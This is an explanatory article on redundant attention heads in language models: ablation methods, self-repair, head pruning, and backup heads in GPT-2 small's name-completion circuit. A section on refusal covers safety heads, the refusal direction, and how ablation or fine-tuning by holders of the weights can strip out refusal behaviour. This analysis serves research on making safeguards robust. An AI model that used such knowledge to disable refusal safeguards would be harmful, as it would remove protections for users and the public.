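# Redundant attention heads and the robustness of refusal and other safety circuits in language models

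## Attention heads, ablation and three kinds of redundancy

An attention head is a small unit inside a language model that moves information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test subject, has 144 heads, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 has 1,024. Researchers usually study what a head does by switching it off and seeing what goes wrong. Often very little does. The head may have been doing nothing useful on that text, or other parts of the model may have already carried the same information or taken over once the head was off. Functional redundancy means that several mechanisms can each sustain a behaviour when the others are removed.

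Redundancy raises a question about method and another about safety. The first is whether it makes a circuit, the set of components that together cause a behaviour, harder to find by switching parts off. The second is whether it makes refusal harder to remove. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds a model's weights can alter them by disabling components, further training or other tampering.

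### What a head adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which run in parallel, and an MLP layer, a block of neurons that processes each position on its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the whole thing as a running sum, the residual stream. Heads and MLP layers take their input from the stream and add their output back to it. If $x^{(l)}$ is the stream at the start of layer $l$, then

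$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \sum_{h} a_h^{(l)} + m^{(l)},$$

where $a_h^{(l)}$ is the output of head $h$ and $m^{(l)}$ the output of the MLP layer. A head computes its output in three steps. It multiplies the vector at each position so far by one matrix, takes a weighted average of the results (the weights are the "attention"), and multiplies that average by an output matrix.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. After "The Colosseum is in", a working model gives "Rome" a higher logit than "Paris", and the gap between those logits is called the logit difference.

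The final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so each logit is nearly a sum with one term per component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call a component's term its direct effect, meaning what it adds to the final logits without passing through any later component. The rescaling step divides by the size of the whole vector, so the sum is exact only if that size stays fixed, and removing a head changes it.

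### Direct and total effect

A head can also matter through what later components do with its output. To capture that, researchers change the head's output, let the rest of the model recompute, and compare the results. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow the definitions from causal inference. Write $y$ for the logit of interest, $z$ for the head's normal output, $z'$ for its replacement and $m$ for the outputs of all the other components. Then

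$$\text{total effect} = y(z', m_{\text{recomputed}}) - y(z, m), \qquad \text{direct effect} = y(z', m) - y(z, m).$$

The direct effect here is a change, so it equals minus the head's own contribution whenever the replacement adds nothing to the answer.

Rushing and Nanda give an example in which the two differ. A head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Replacing its output while everything else stays frozen lowers the logit by 0.5. If the later layers recompute, the logit falls by only 0.2, because changes in later components offset the other 0.3. This offset is self-repair.

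If removing a head lowers a logit by less than the head's direct effect, that need not mean another head has taken over its work. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later component, responding to the first, subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit drops by only $0.3x$. This counts as $0.7x$ of self-repair, although no other component has replaced the first. If repair is complete, so that a head has a large direct effect but no total effect, Rushing and Nanda admit that its "true" importance would be unclear.

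### Three ways to remove a head

Ablating a head means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the current input. Li and Janson (2024) describe the common choices in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on a different, randomly chosen text.

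A head's output is the sum of its average and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation deletes both, while mean ablation deletes only the varying part, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model.

Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information the head carried about the input. "Spoofing" is harm from the replacement value itself, which can make the model process the input as if it were a different text, or give it a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, for the median component, this "optimal" ablation did a ninth of the damage of zero ablation,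 less than a fifth of that of resample ablation and a third of that of mean ablation. All four methods discard the same information, so most of the damage the standard methods measured on that task was spoofing. The choice of method mattered less in *Successor Heads* (2023), which studied heads that continue ordered series such as days or numbers and found much the same results with mean and resample ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat the three standard methods as uncontrolled doses of one intervention, and on that basis dispute that backup heads "switch on".

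Spoofing inflates a head's apparent importance and self-repair deflates it. A single ablation score can contain both.

### When removing a head does nothing

Faulty ablation code or an insensitive metric can produce a null result, so both should be ruled out before attributing the result to redundancy. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited existing code that was meant to zero single heads in GPT-2 small. The code acted after the step that mixes all the heads of a layer together, so it had never removed an individual head. On a copying task, its scores for the 144 heads had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Accuracy can also fail to show a head's effect. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on Huang's arithmetic task, so its accuracy could not fall, and 99.5% on the copying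 task, where removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its answer.

If the experiment is sound and the behaviour still survives, the simplest case is that the head is idle, meaning it contributes nothing on these inputs, whatever it does on others.

In the second case, another head carries the same signal in parallel. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same structure as an OR gate, in which either input is enough.

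How often this happens inside language models is uncertain. Mueller concedes that as of 2024 nobody had shown a clear case in a large model, because causes in neural networks usually add up. Say two heads each contribute 2 to a logit difference of 4. Removing one leaves 2, so the answer is still right and accuracy does not change, but the halved logit difference shows that the head contributed. For the removal of either head to have almost no effect on a finer measure like this, something after them has to saturate, so that the second copy of the signal adds almost nothing to the first.

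The third case is the backup head, which matters little in the intact model but much more once another head is removed. Researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing names. Mueller compares the main head to Suzy, whose rock breaks a bottle, and the backup to Billy, whose rock arrives after the bottle has broken. Mueller thinks ablating one head at a time would find the main head and miss only the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, because a backup that fully restored the model's behavior would hide both heads. Heimersheim and Nanda report that backups seem to restore only part of what is lost, so ablation still reveals the main head but understates its importance.

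| | Remove A | Remove B | B's contribution once A is gone | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A idle, B does the work | no change | behaviour fails | same as before | behaviour fails |
| A and B in parallel | little or no change | little or no change | same as before | behaviour fails |
| A main head, B backup | small loss | little or no change | grows | behaviour fails |

Sorting heads is harder than the table suggests, because one must first know which B to pair with A, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. To find a backup, one can remove the heads already known to matter and see which others gain importance. This step is necessary because, as Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical in every measurement taken one head at a time on the intact model. Parallel heads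 offer no such starting point, but the reverse experiment, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for OR gates, can help. One runs the model on an input that spoils the behaviour, inserts one head's output from a run where the behaviour occurs, and checks whether the behaviour returns. This test will detect either parallel head on its own.

### Refusal in the same terms

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, harmful or not. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe what comes next: developers fine-tune chat models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. In the plainest version they mix ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals, and adjust the weights $\theta$ to minimise

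$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which makes each token $y_t$ of the desired answer more probable given the prompt $x$ and the answer so far. It takes surprisingly little. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusals can make up about 5% of the examples and still produce safe responses to roughly 95% of toxic prompts. The lesson is also a crude one: Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace the refusal of innocent requests to harmless wording that models learned to associate with refusing.

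That loss doesn't specify where in the network refusal should sit, or in how many copies, but the training method seems to influence this. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared plain fine-tuning with training on written-out safety reasoning and with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Across three models, the reasoning-based method consistently produced a distinct kind of internal refusal computation. No method achieved all three of spreading refusal beyond a few fragile components, preserving general ability and keeping refusal correctable with small edits.

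Researchers look for refusal inside a model at two levels. A safety head is a head whose ablation makes the model markedly less likely to refuse harmful requests. The refusal direction is a vector in the residual stream that influences refusal, and Arditi and colleagues define it as a difference in means. At layer $l$,

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x^{(l)}(t),$$

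the average state of the stream over a set of harmful prompts minus the average over harmless ones. The stream is a sum of component outputs, so this difference is a sum too, with one term for each earlier head and MLP layer. A single direction can therefore be the work of three heads or of three hundred. Finding one direction does not settle how redundant the machinery behind it is, and a large number of contributing heads is no guarantee against a failure at the one direction they share.

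### Surviving removal and surviving retraining

If refusal depends on a few heads, an obvious remedy is to spread it over many. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, since disabling any small group of heads should then no longer be enough to remove refusal. This is a good argument about ablation, but it does not automatically extend to tamper resistance, the ability of a safeguard to survive deliberate changes to a model's weights. Ablation silences chosen parts of a network and leaves every other weight unchanged. The redundancy consists of those other weights, and fine-tuning can change all of them at once.

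Suppose a toy model refuses whenever a score exceeds 5, and ten heads each add 1 to the score. Someone ablating heads has to find and remove five of them before refusal stops. Gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning, adjusts all the weights together, so it can bring the score down to 5 by halving each head's contribution, without removing any head or changing any one greatly. If a single head supplied all 10 points, training would have to take 5 points off that head instead of half a point off each of ten, which would take ten times as long at the same step size. In this toy model, spreading refusal across heads makes it easier to train away. Fine-tuning could also leave all ten heads unchanged and raise the threshold, a single change that overrides all of them.

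Real networks are not this linear, and backup heads may offer some temporary protection against fine-tuning. A fully dormant backup has no influence on the intact model's output, so at first it receives little gradient and changes little. It might survive the early steps and maintain refusal while the main heads weaken. But as it begins to affect the output, its gradient grows, and further training can weaken it too.

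## Pruning heads from translation models and BERT

In May 2019 two groups independently reported that trained transformers work nearly as well after many of their attention heads are pruned, or permanently removed. Both groups studied machine translation and measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. A translation transformer has an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that generates the translation. Its heads fall into three sets: encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention, and encoder-decoder attention, which gives the decoder information about the source sentence.

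### One head at a time

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads one at a time, without retraining, in an English–French translation model with 16 heads per attention layer. Of the 96 heads in encoder self-attention, only 8 changed BLEU significantly when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 improved it. The largest loss was 0.53 points, from a baseline of 36.05. They also tested BERT, a 144-head Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of its heads also made little difference. In both models, the effects of removing a head correlated above 0.5 across two test sets from different domains, so they were not specific to one set of sentences.

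The team then reduced one layer at a time to its single best head, leaving the rest of the network intact. No layer of BERT lost a significant amount of accuracy; the worst lost about one percentage point. Most layers of the translation model also lost little performance, but reducing its last encoder-decoder layer lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU. These results look better than they should because the team chose the best heads on the test data. When it chose them on separate data, all of BERT's layers and half of the translation model's still showed no significant change.

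### Ranking heads by gradient

Pruning heads from the whole network at once requires some way of choosing them, since BERT's 144 heads have $2^{144}$ possible subsets. Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone, and asked how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to that variable:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|.$$

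Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$, and the two forms are equal by the chain rule. The score estimates how much removing the head would change the loss, assuming that the slope of the loss at $\xi_h = 1$ stays the same all the way to $\xi_h = 0$. The absolute value prevents examples where the head helps from cancelling examples where it hurts. One forward and one backward pass over the data score all the heads together, whereas ablation needs a separate evaluation for each head.

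The team normalised the scores within each layer, then removed the lowest-ranked heads, 10% of the total at a time. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before quality noticeably suffered. Beyond those points, quality dropped sharply. The limit depended on the task and the kind of attention. A BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative could lose up to 60% of its heads. Removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads ruined the translations, but BLEU stayed around 30 even when only a fifth of the heads in either kind of self-attention remained.

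### Learned gates and the heads that survived

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) began by identifying three roles among the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translation model. Positional heads put their largest attention weight on the same adjacent position, either just before or just after the current word, at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, clearly more often than a guess based on distance would. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Several heads seemed to track the same grammatical relation, which hints at duplication.

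To find out whether the other heads mattered, the team multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and trained the model to close as many gates as it could. The natural penalty is the number of open gates, but a count moves in jumps and so has no useful gradient. They therefore drew each gate at random, during training, from a distribution over the interval from 0 to 1 with extra probability at exactly 0 and exactly 1. Training can adjust the parameters $\phi_i$ of that distribution smoothly. The objective was

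$$L(\theta,\phi) = L_{\text{translation}}(\theta,\phi) + \lambda \sum_i \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ are the model's weights, the sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. In practice the gates ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed, so the team could simply delete the closed heads.

On news-style text, pruning 38 of the model's 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, pruning all but 4 heads lowered it by 0.25. Pruning removed the positional and syntactic heads last, and with 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had heads for every role the team had identified. With fewer than 17, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track syntax as well.

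Voita and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder while pruning it, so the surviving heads could learn the work of the lost ones, while Michel and colleagues pruned heads without changing the remaining weights. With about a fifth of the encoder heads left, the fine-tuned model scored 0.15 BLEU below its starting point, and the one without fine-tuning scored about 6 BLEU below. The models and languages differ, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole gap, but the 38-of-48 figure is evidence of what a network can relearn as well as what its other heads already did.

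Heads that can be removed from a finished model may still have been useful earlier in training. Voita and colleagues trained new models from scratch with as few heads in each layer as the pruned models had, and these translated worse than the pruned ones (28.41 against 28.90 BLEU for the smallest news-text model). Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller translation model at successive stages of training. In the first two epochs, quality fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, regardless of which ones they were. By about the tenth, a group of unimportant heads had emerged.

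### Why single losses do not add up

Michel and colleagues' results show that most heads can be removed one at a time, but not together. In their encoder table, the score changes from removing each of the 96 heads alone sum to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU. If these effects were additive, removing all of the encoder's self-attention would raise the score to nearly 39. But removing four-fifths of it lowered the score to around 30.

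Parallel heads would produce this gap, since testing one head at a time leaves the other copies of the signal in place. The gradient score has the same weakness, because it measures each head while all the others are active. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) criticizes early pruning methods generally for scoring heads in isolation, which meant they could not account for overlap between heads. Learned gates handle overlap better because training closes them together, and once one duplicate is gone, removing the other hurts performance more.

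Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, directly compared gradient and ablation measures of component importance. Ye trained small transformers, with four layers of four heads each, to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, and tested them on longer lists. Ye scored each component by the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights and by the accuracy lost when it alone was ablated. On reversal, the two rankings agreed fairly well (a mean correlation of 0.72). On sorting, the correlation averaged 0.27 over ten models and was −0.18 in one of them. Components that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation, which Ye calls "Gradient Bloats", were concentrated in the second layer. Those that ranked much higher by ablation, the "Hidden Heroes", were concentrated in the last.

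On the sorting task, ablating one Bloat head lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and ablating a model's Bloat heads together lowered it by 43.8. The joint loss is 14 times the average single loss. Ye describes it as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but the natural prediction is the sum of the single losses. Ye counted 35 Bloat heads across the ten models. If the joint test removed all of them, the single losses would predict a drop of about 11 points per model. The actual drop was about four times that, which is still a large interaction. In one model, the single ablations raised accuracy by half a point on average, while the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero.

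Ye concludes that gradients overvalue redundant early components. The sorting results fit the opposite reading at least as well, that these components mattered and single ablation underestimated them. Removing the top two Bloats from a sorting model lowered its score by 25.4 points on average, against 13.9 for the top two Heroes, which is the order the gradient would predict. Michel and colleagues found something similar in 2019, when pruning by gradient score preserved more quality than pruning by single-head ablation results. On reversal, however, the gradient was misleading, since removing the Heroes lowered the score by 36.4 points and removing the Bloats lowered it by only 10.1.

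A component's position in the network caused part of the distortion. In the sorting models, the average gradient fell from 0.172 in the second layer to 0.052 in the fourth, so an early head could outrank a late one without doing more. Michel and colleagues' normalisation within layers removes these differences. Their formula also uses the gradient at a head's output, while Ye used the gradient at its weights. Ye's experiment therefore tests a score related to the 2019 one, but not identical to it. It is not known whether the same pattern appears in large pretrained models.

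### Pruning decoder language models

Current chat models have only a decoder and are far larger than the models of 2019. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), an early test of the 2019 method at scale, applied the gradient score to OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. Average accuracy over 14 tasks hardly changed until about 70% of the heads had been removed.

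Recent work finds that newer models can also lose heads with little effect on multiple-choice questions, but that other tasks suffer much more. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed an eighth of the heads from the small model Qwen3-4B without retraining it. Its average on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 0.649 to 0.643, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require written solutions, fell from 0.861 to 0.317. The same cut did less damage to other models, with Google's Gemma-3-12B falling from 0.715 to 0.667 on GSM8K. The benchmarks probably differ because a multiple-choice test only compares the scores of a few fixed answers, while a written solution can fail at any step. Removing heads also changes the scale of the model's vectors, so one remedy is to correct that scale after pruning. Liu and Liu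 (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, did this while pruning heads from the later layers of four models, and their method's advantage over others was largest on tasks that require writing text.

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (lower is better), is also a stricter test than multiple choice. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing heads in *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, again without retraining. On Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, a gradient score did best, but perplexity still rose from 11.1 with an eighth of the heads removed to 17.7 with a quarter removed and 47.9 with half removed. Three other criteria gave perplexities between 1,870 and 20,009 when used to remove half of the heads.

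The 2019 pattern broadly holds. Many heads can be removed, but fewer at once than tests of single heads suggest, and the choice of heads matters a great deal. The share a model can lose also depends on the test, as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) show in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. They froze the weights of GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and trained gates to remove as many heads as possible without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text. The gates closed 729 of 1,200 heads, and perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number at random raised it to 146.82.

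By that measure, the model was better off without the 729 heads. But before pruning, it could continue 5,540 passages of its training data word for word for 32 tokens, and afterwards it could continue only 473. The heads had been helping with recitation, which the Wikipedia test did not measure. Gates fitted to a different benchmark removed a different set of heads. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), removing whole attention layers changed how well models' confidence matched their accuracy and how faithful their explanations were, and these changes did not simply follow the drop in accuracy. A model pruned for perplexity could also lose some of its refusals without the perplexity score revealing it, which is a reason to test safety-critical weights separately.

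### Idle, duplicated or held in reserve

A successful pruning run shows that a model has spare capacity on the tested metric, but not what kind of redundancy it has. Pruning can remove idle heads, parallel heads or backup heads without loss, as long as enough of the right ones remain.

There is good evidence that some heads are idle. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it must attend to something even when nothing is relevant. Sok and colleagues found that many heads, especially in later layers, put most of their weight on the token that marks the start of every text, which has no content of its own. Removing any one of these heads hardly changed accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam. In the simplified theoretical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), the number of removable heads is close to the total minus the number of hidden features to detect, which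 leaves about one head per feature.

Other results are hard to explain only by the removed heads being idle. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) notes that pruning half of a model's heads can also remove components that would have repaired the damage. When the removed half included many of the heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, models still repaired some of the damage, but larger models repaired less.

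Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that heads can substitute for one another in *Causal Head Gating*. They froze the weights of four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and fitted each set of gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure to keep heads and once with a slight pressure to drop them. A head counted as helping the task if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as irrelevant if its gate opened under one pressure and closed under the other. About 64% of heads were irrelevant to grammar and common-sense questions, but only 39% to mathematics.

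When the fitting was repeated with ten random seeds, around 70% of heads counted as helpful on the grammar task in at least one run, but only about 1% did in all ten. Each run had found a different set of heads that could perform the task, so a head that looked irrelevant in one run could be needed in another. The runs agreed more in mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads were helpful every time. Relearning cannot explain the substitutions, since the weights never changed. The gating results don't show whether the alternative sets were already working side by side in the intact model or whether some heads began to contribute only after others were switched off.

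## Backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit

Telling parallel heads from backups requires knowing what each head does before and after another head is removed. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked this out for one task in GPT-2 small and came across the first known backup heads.

The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The team generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the recipient's name minus that of the giver's. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and gave the recipient's name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

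A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads that does something close to this.

### One sentence through the circuit

The circuit first detects the repeated name. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Four induction heads get the same information indirectly. Two previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and the induction heads use it to attend from the second "John" to "went". Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, by predicting "went" after the next "John", but here their output indicates the position of the first "John".

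At the last word, "to", four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on. Their output changes what the next group of heads attends to, steering it away from John. The signal has two parts, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. To separate them, the team replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had different names or a different name order. The results fitted

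$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1 for the correct name signal, 0 for a random name and −1 for the reversed one. With both signals reversed, the logit difference fell to −3.16, and the model chose John about as firmly as it had chosen Mary.

Three name-mover heads then produce the answer. Also at "to", they attend to the earlier names and copy the ones they attend to into the prediction. Because of the S-inhibition signal, they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which raises its logit. Two negative name movers also attend to the names but write in the opposite direction, lowering the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident to reduce its loss when it is wrong.

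The team found all this by working backwards from the logits with a method they called path patching. It replaces a head's output with the output it gives on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes, such as the one straight to the logits. All other heads keep their normal outputs, so they cannot respond to the change. MLP layers on the route do recompute their outputs, so the measured effect is slightly broader than a strictly direct effect.

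"Interpretability in the Wild" removes a head entirely by mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved part of the signal, because they all repeat one name.

The researchers did not study the MLP layers closely. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

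### Removing the name movers

Each class contained more than one head, so the team checked whether they had found all the name movers by ablating the three they knew about. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Gong and colleagues, who recovered the backups by conditional ablation in 2026, measured a fall of 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the damaged model. Heads that had helped only slightly before were now the main contributors. They named eight of these heads backup name movers, choosing those that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they admit was arbitrary.

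Only four of these eight heads acted like name movers in the intact model, attending to names and copying them. Two attended equally to Mary and John and copied both, which adds little to the logit difference. One favoured John, the wrong answer. The last attended to the second "John", and the paper describes it in one place as copying that name and in another as writing against it.

The team also removed heads one after another from the isolated circuit, with every head outside it already ablated:

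| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| One name mover | 2.26 |
| Two name movers | 1.91 |
| All three name movers | 2.11 |
| All three and two backups | 1.65 |
| All three and four backups | 1.37 |
| All three and six backups | 0.81 |

Removing the third name mover raised the score, presumably because the remaining heads more than made up for its loss. After that the score fell gradually, and no single backup head was decisive. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 19% in the isolated circuit and by 5% in the whole model, which suggests that heads outside the circuit's 26 also help compensate.

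The reason a model would have such backups is unclear. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favors networks that still work without them. They also thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and more likely to produce parts that look redundant on one narrow task. Most of the name movers and backups also helped GPT-2 small continue repeated strings of random tokens, so their function isn't limited to IOI. Two heads with overlapping roles in IOI may differ on other tasks.

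### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backup heads showed that a circuit can account for a model's normal behaviour yet omit heads that matter, so the team proposed three tests. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when every head outside $C$ is ablated.

The first test is faithfulness, which requires the circuit alone to perform about as well as the model:

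$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ should be small.}$$

The gap was 0.46, which means that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The team also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the eight backups or the negative name movers, and its gap was only 0.1. The simpler circuit would therefore have been judged better on faithfulness alone.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, used the IOI circuit as their main case and found that seemingly minor changes to the method had large effects on the score. For example, one can ablate a head's whole output or only its connections to particular later heads. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole outputs.

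The size of a circuit also depends on the faithfulness score it has to reach. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) searched for IOI circuits among the 32,491 connections of a model with 144 heads. After ordinary fine-tuning, 1,000 connections were enough to reach 85% faithfulness, but reaching 95% took 16,000, about half of the network. After adversarial training, 2,000 were enough for 95%. The ordinary model seems to have many components that each contribute a little, and it is hard to say how many of them a circuit should include.

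Completeness, the second test, is the one that backups make difficult. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. The first would pass the faithfulness test by itself, although it is only half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore required the circuit and the model to go on behaving alike when both lose the same heads:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every subset } K \text{ of } C.$$

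If $C$ is the first of the two identical circuits and $K$ is all of $C$, removing $K$ leaves nothing of $C$, but the model still succeeds by using the second circuit. Similarly, if the IOI circuit excludes the backup heads, removing the name movers leaves the circuit with no heads to copy "Mary", but the model keeps 95% of its logit difference.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and a missing backup can be detected only when $K$ contains the heads it stands in for. The team sampled subsets in three ways. They judged the gaps from random subsets and whole classes of heads to be small. The third method built $K$ one head at a time, each time drawing a few candidates at random and adding the one whose removal changed the circuit's score most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, and gaps of similar size for the 13-head circuit. Adding the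 backups had fixed the failure that led to their discovery, but the circuit was still incomplete.

Wang and colleagues could not identify what was missing because these subsets mixed heads from several classes. All four subsets they list contain at least one induction head and at least one previous-token head. The circuit may therefore lack additional heads that detect duplicates or copy names.

Later work often uses a version of this test that needs less compute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), following earlier research, removes the whole circuit once and checks whether performance falls as far as it does when the entire model is ablated. This would reveal a second, identical circuit. It could easily miss a backup name mover, because removing the whole IOI circuit also removes the S-inhibition heads, and without them a backup receives little information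 about which name to copy.

The third test, minimality, looks for heads that the circuit does not need. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

The set $K$ is needed because removing a backup appears to have little effect until the name movers are gone. Every head passed the test, meaning that its removal changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, although the two weakest backups only moved it from 0.45 to 0.41. The 1% threshold is low, and using the absolute value makes the test even easier to pass, because a head also passes if removing it improves the score. The third name mover passed this way, with an improvement of 0.20.

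### Copy suppression

Path patching on the damaged model also showed that the two negative name movers suppressed "Mary" less than before, and that one of them had begun to promote it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained much of this in *Copy Suppression* by studying that head on ordinary web text as well as on IOI.

Copy suppression begins when earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. The suppressing head detects this prediction, attends back to the token's earlier appearance, and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which leaves "war" as the most likely continuation.

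McDougall and colleagues tested this account on the head's weights and on its behaviour. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. This shifted the model's predictions 23.1% as far as ablating the head's entire direct effect did, so they attribute the other 76.9% to copy suppression. The head also makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so. This fits the earlier guess about hedging, though the team was not sure that hedging is why the head forms.

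In an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", and the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, but not enough to change the answer. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing the name movers' signal to the negative heads with one from a prompt with unrelated names. The negative heads' extra attention to "Mary" over "John" almost disappeared, falling to 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other.

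To work out how much of the repair this explains, they compared each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$. The share of the repair due to head $c$ is

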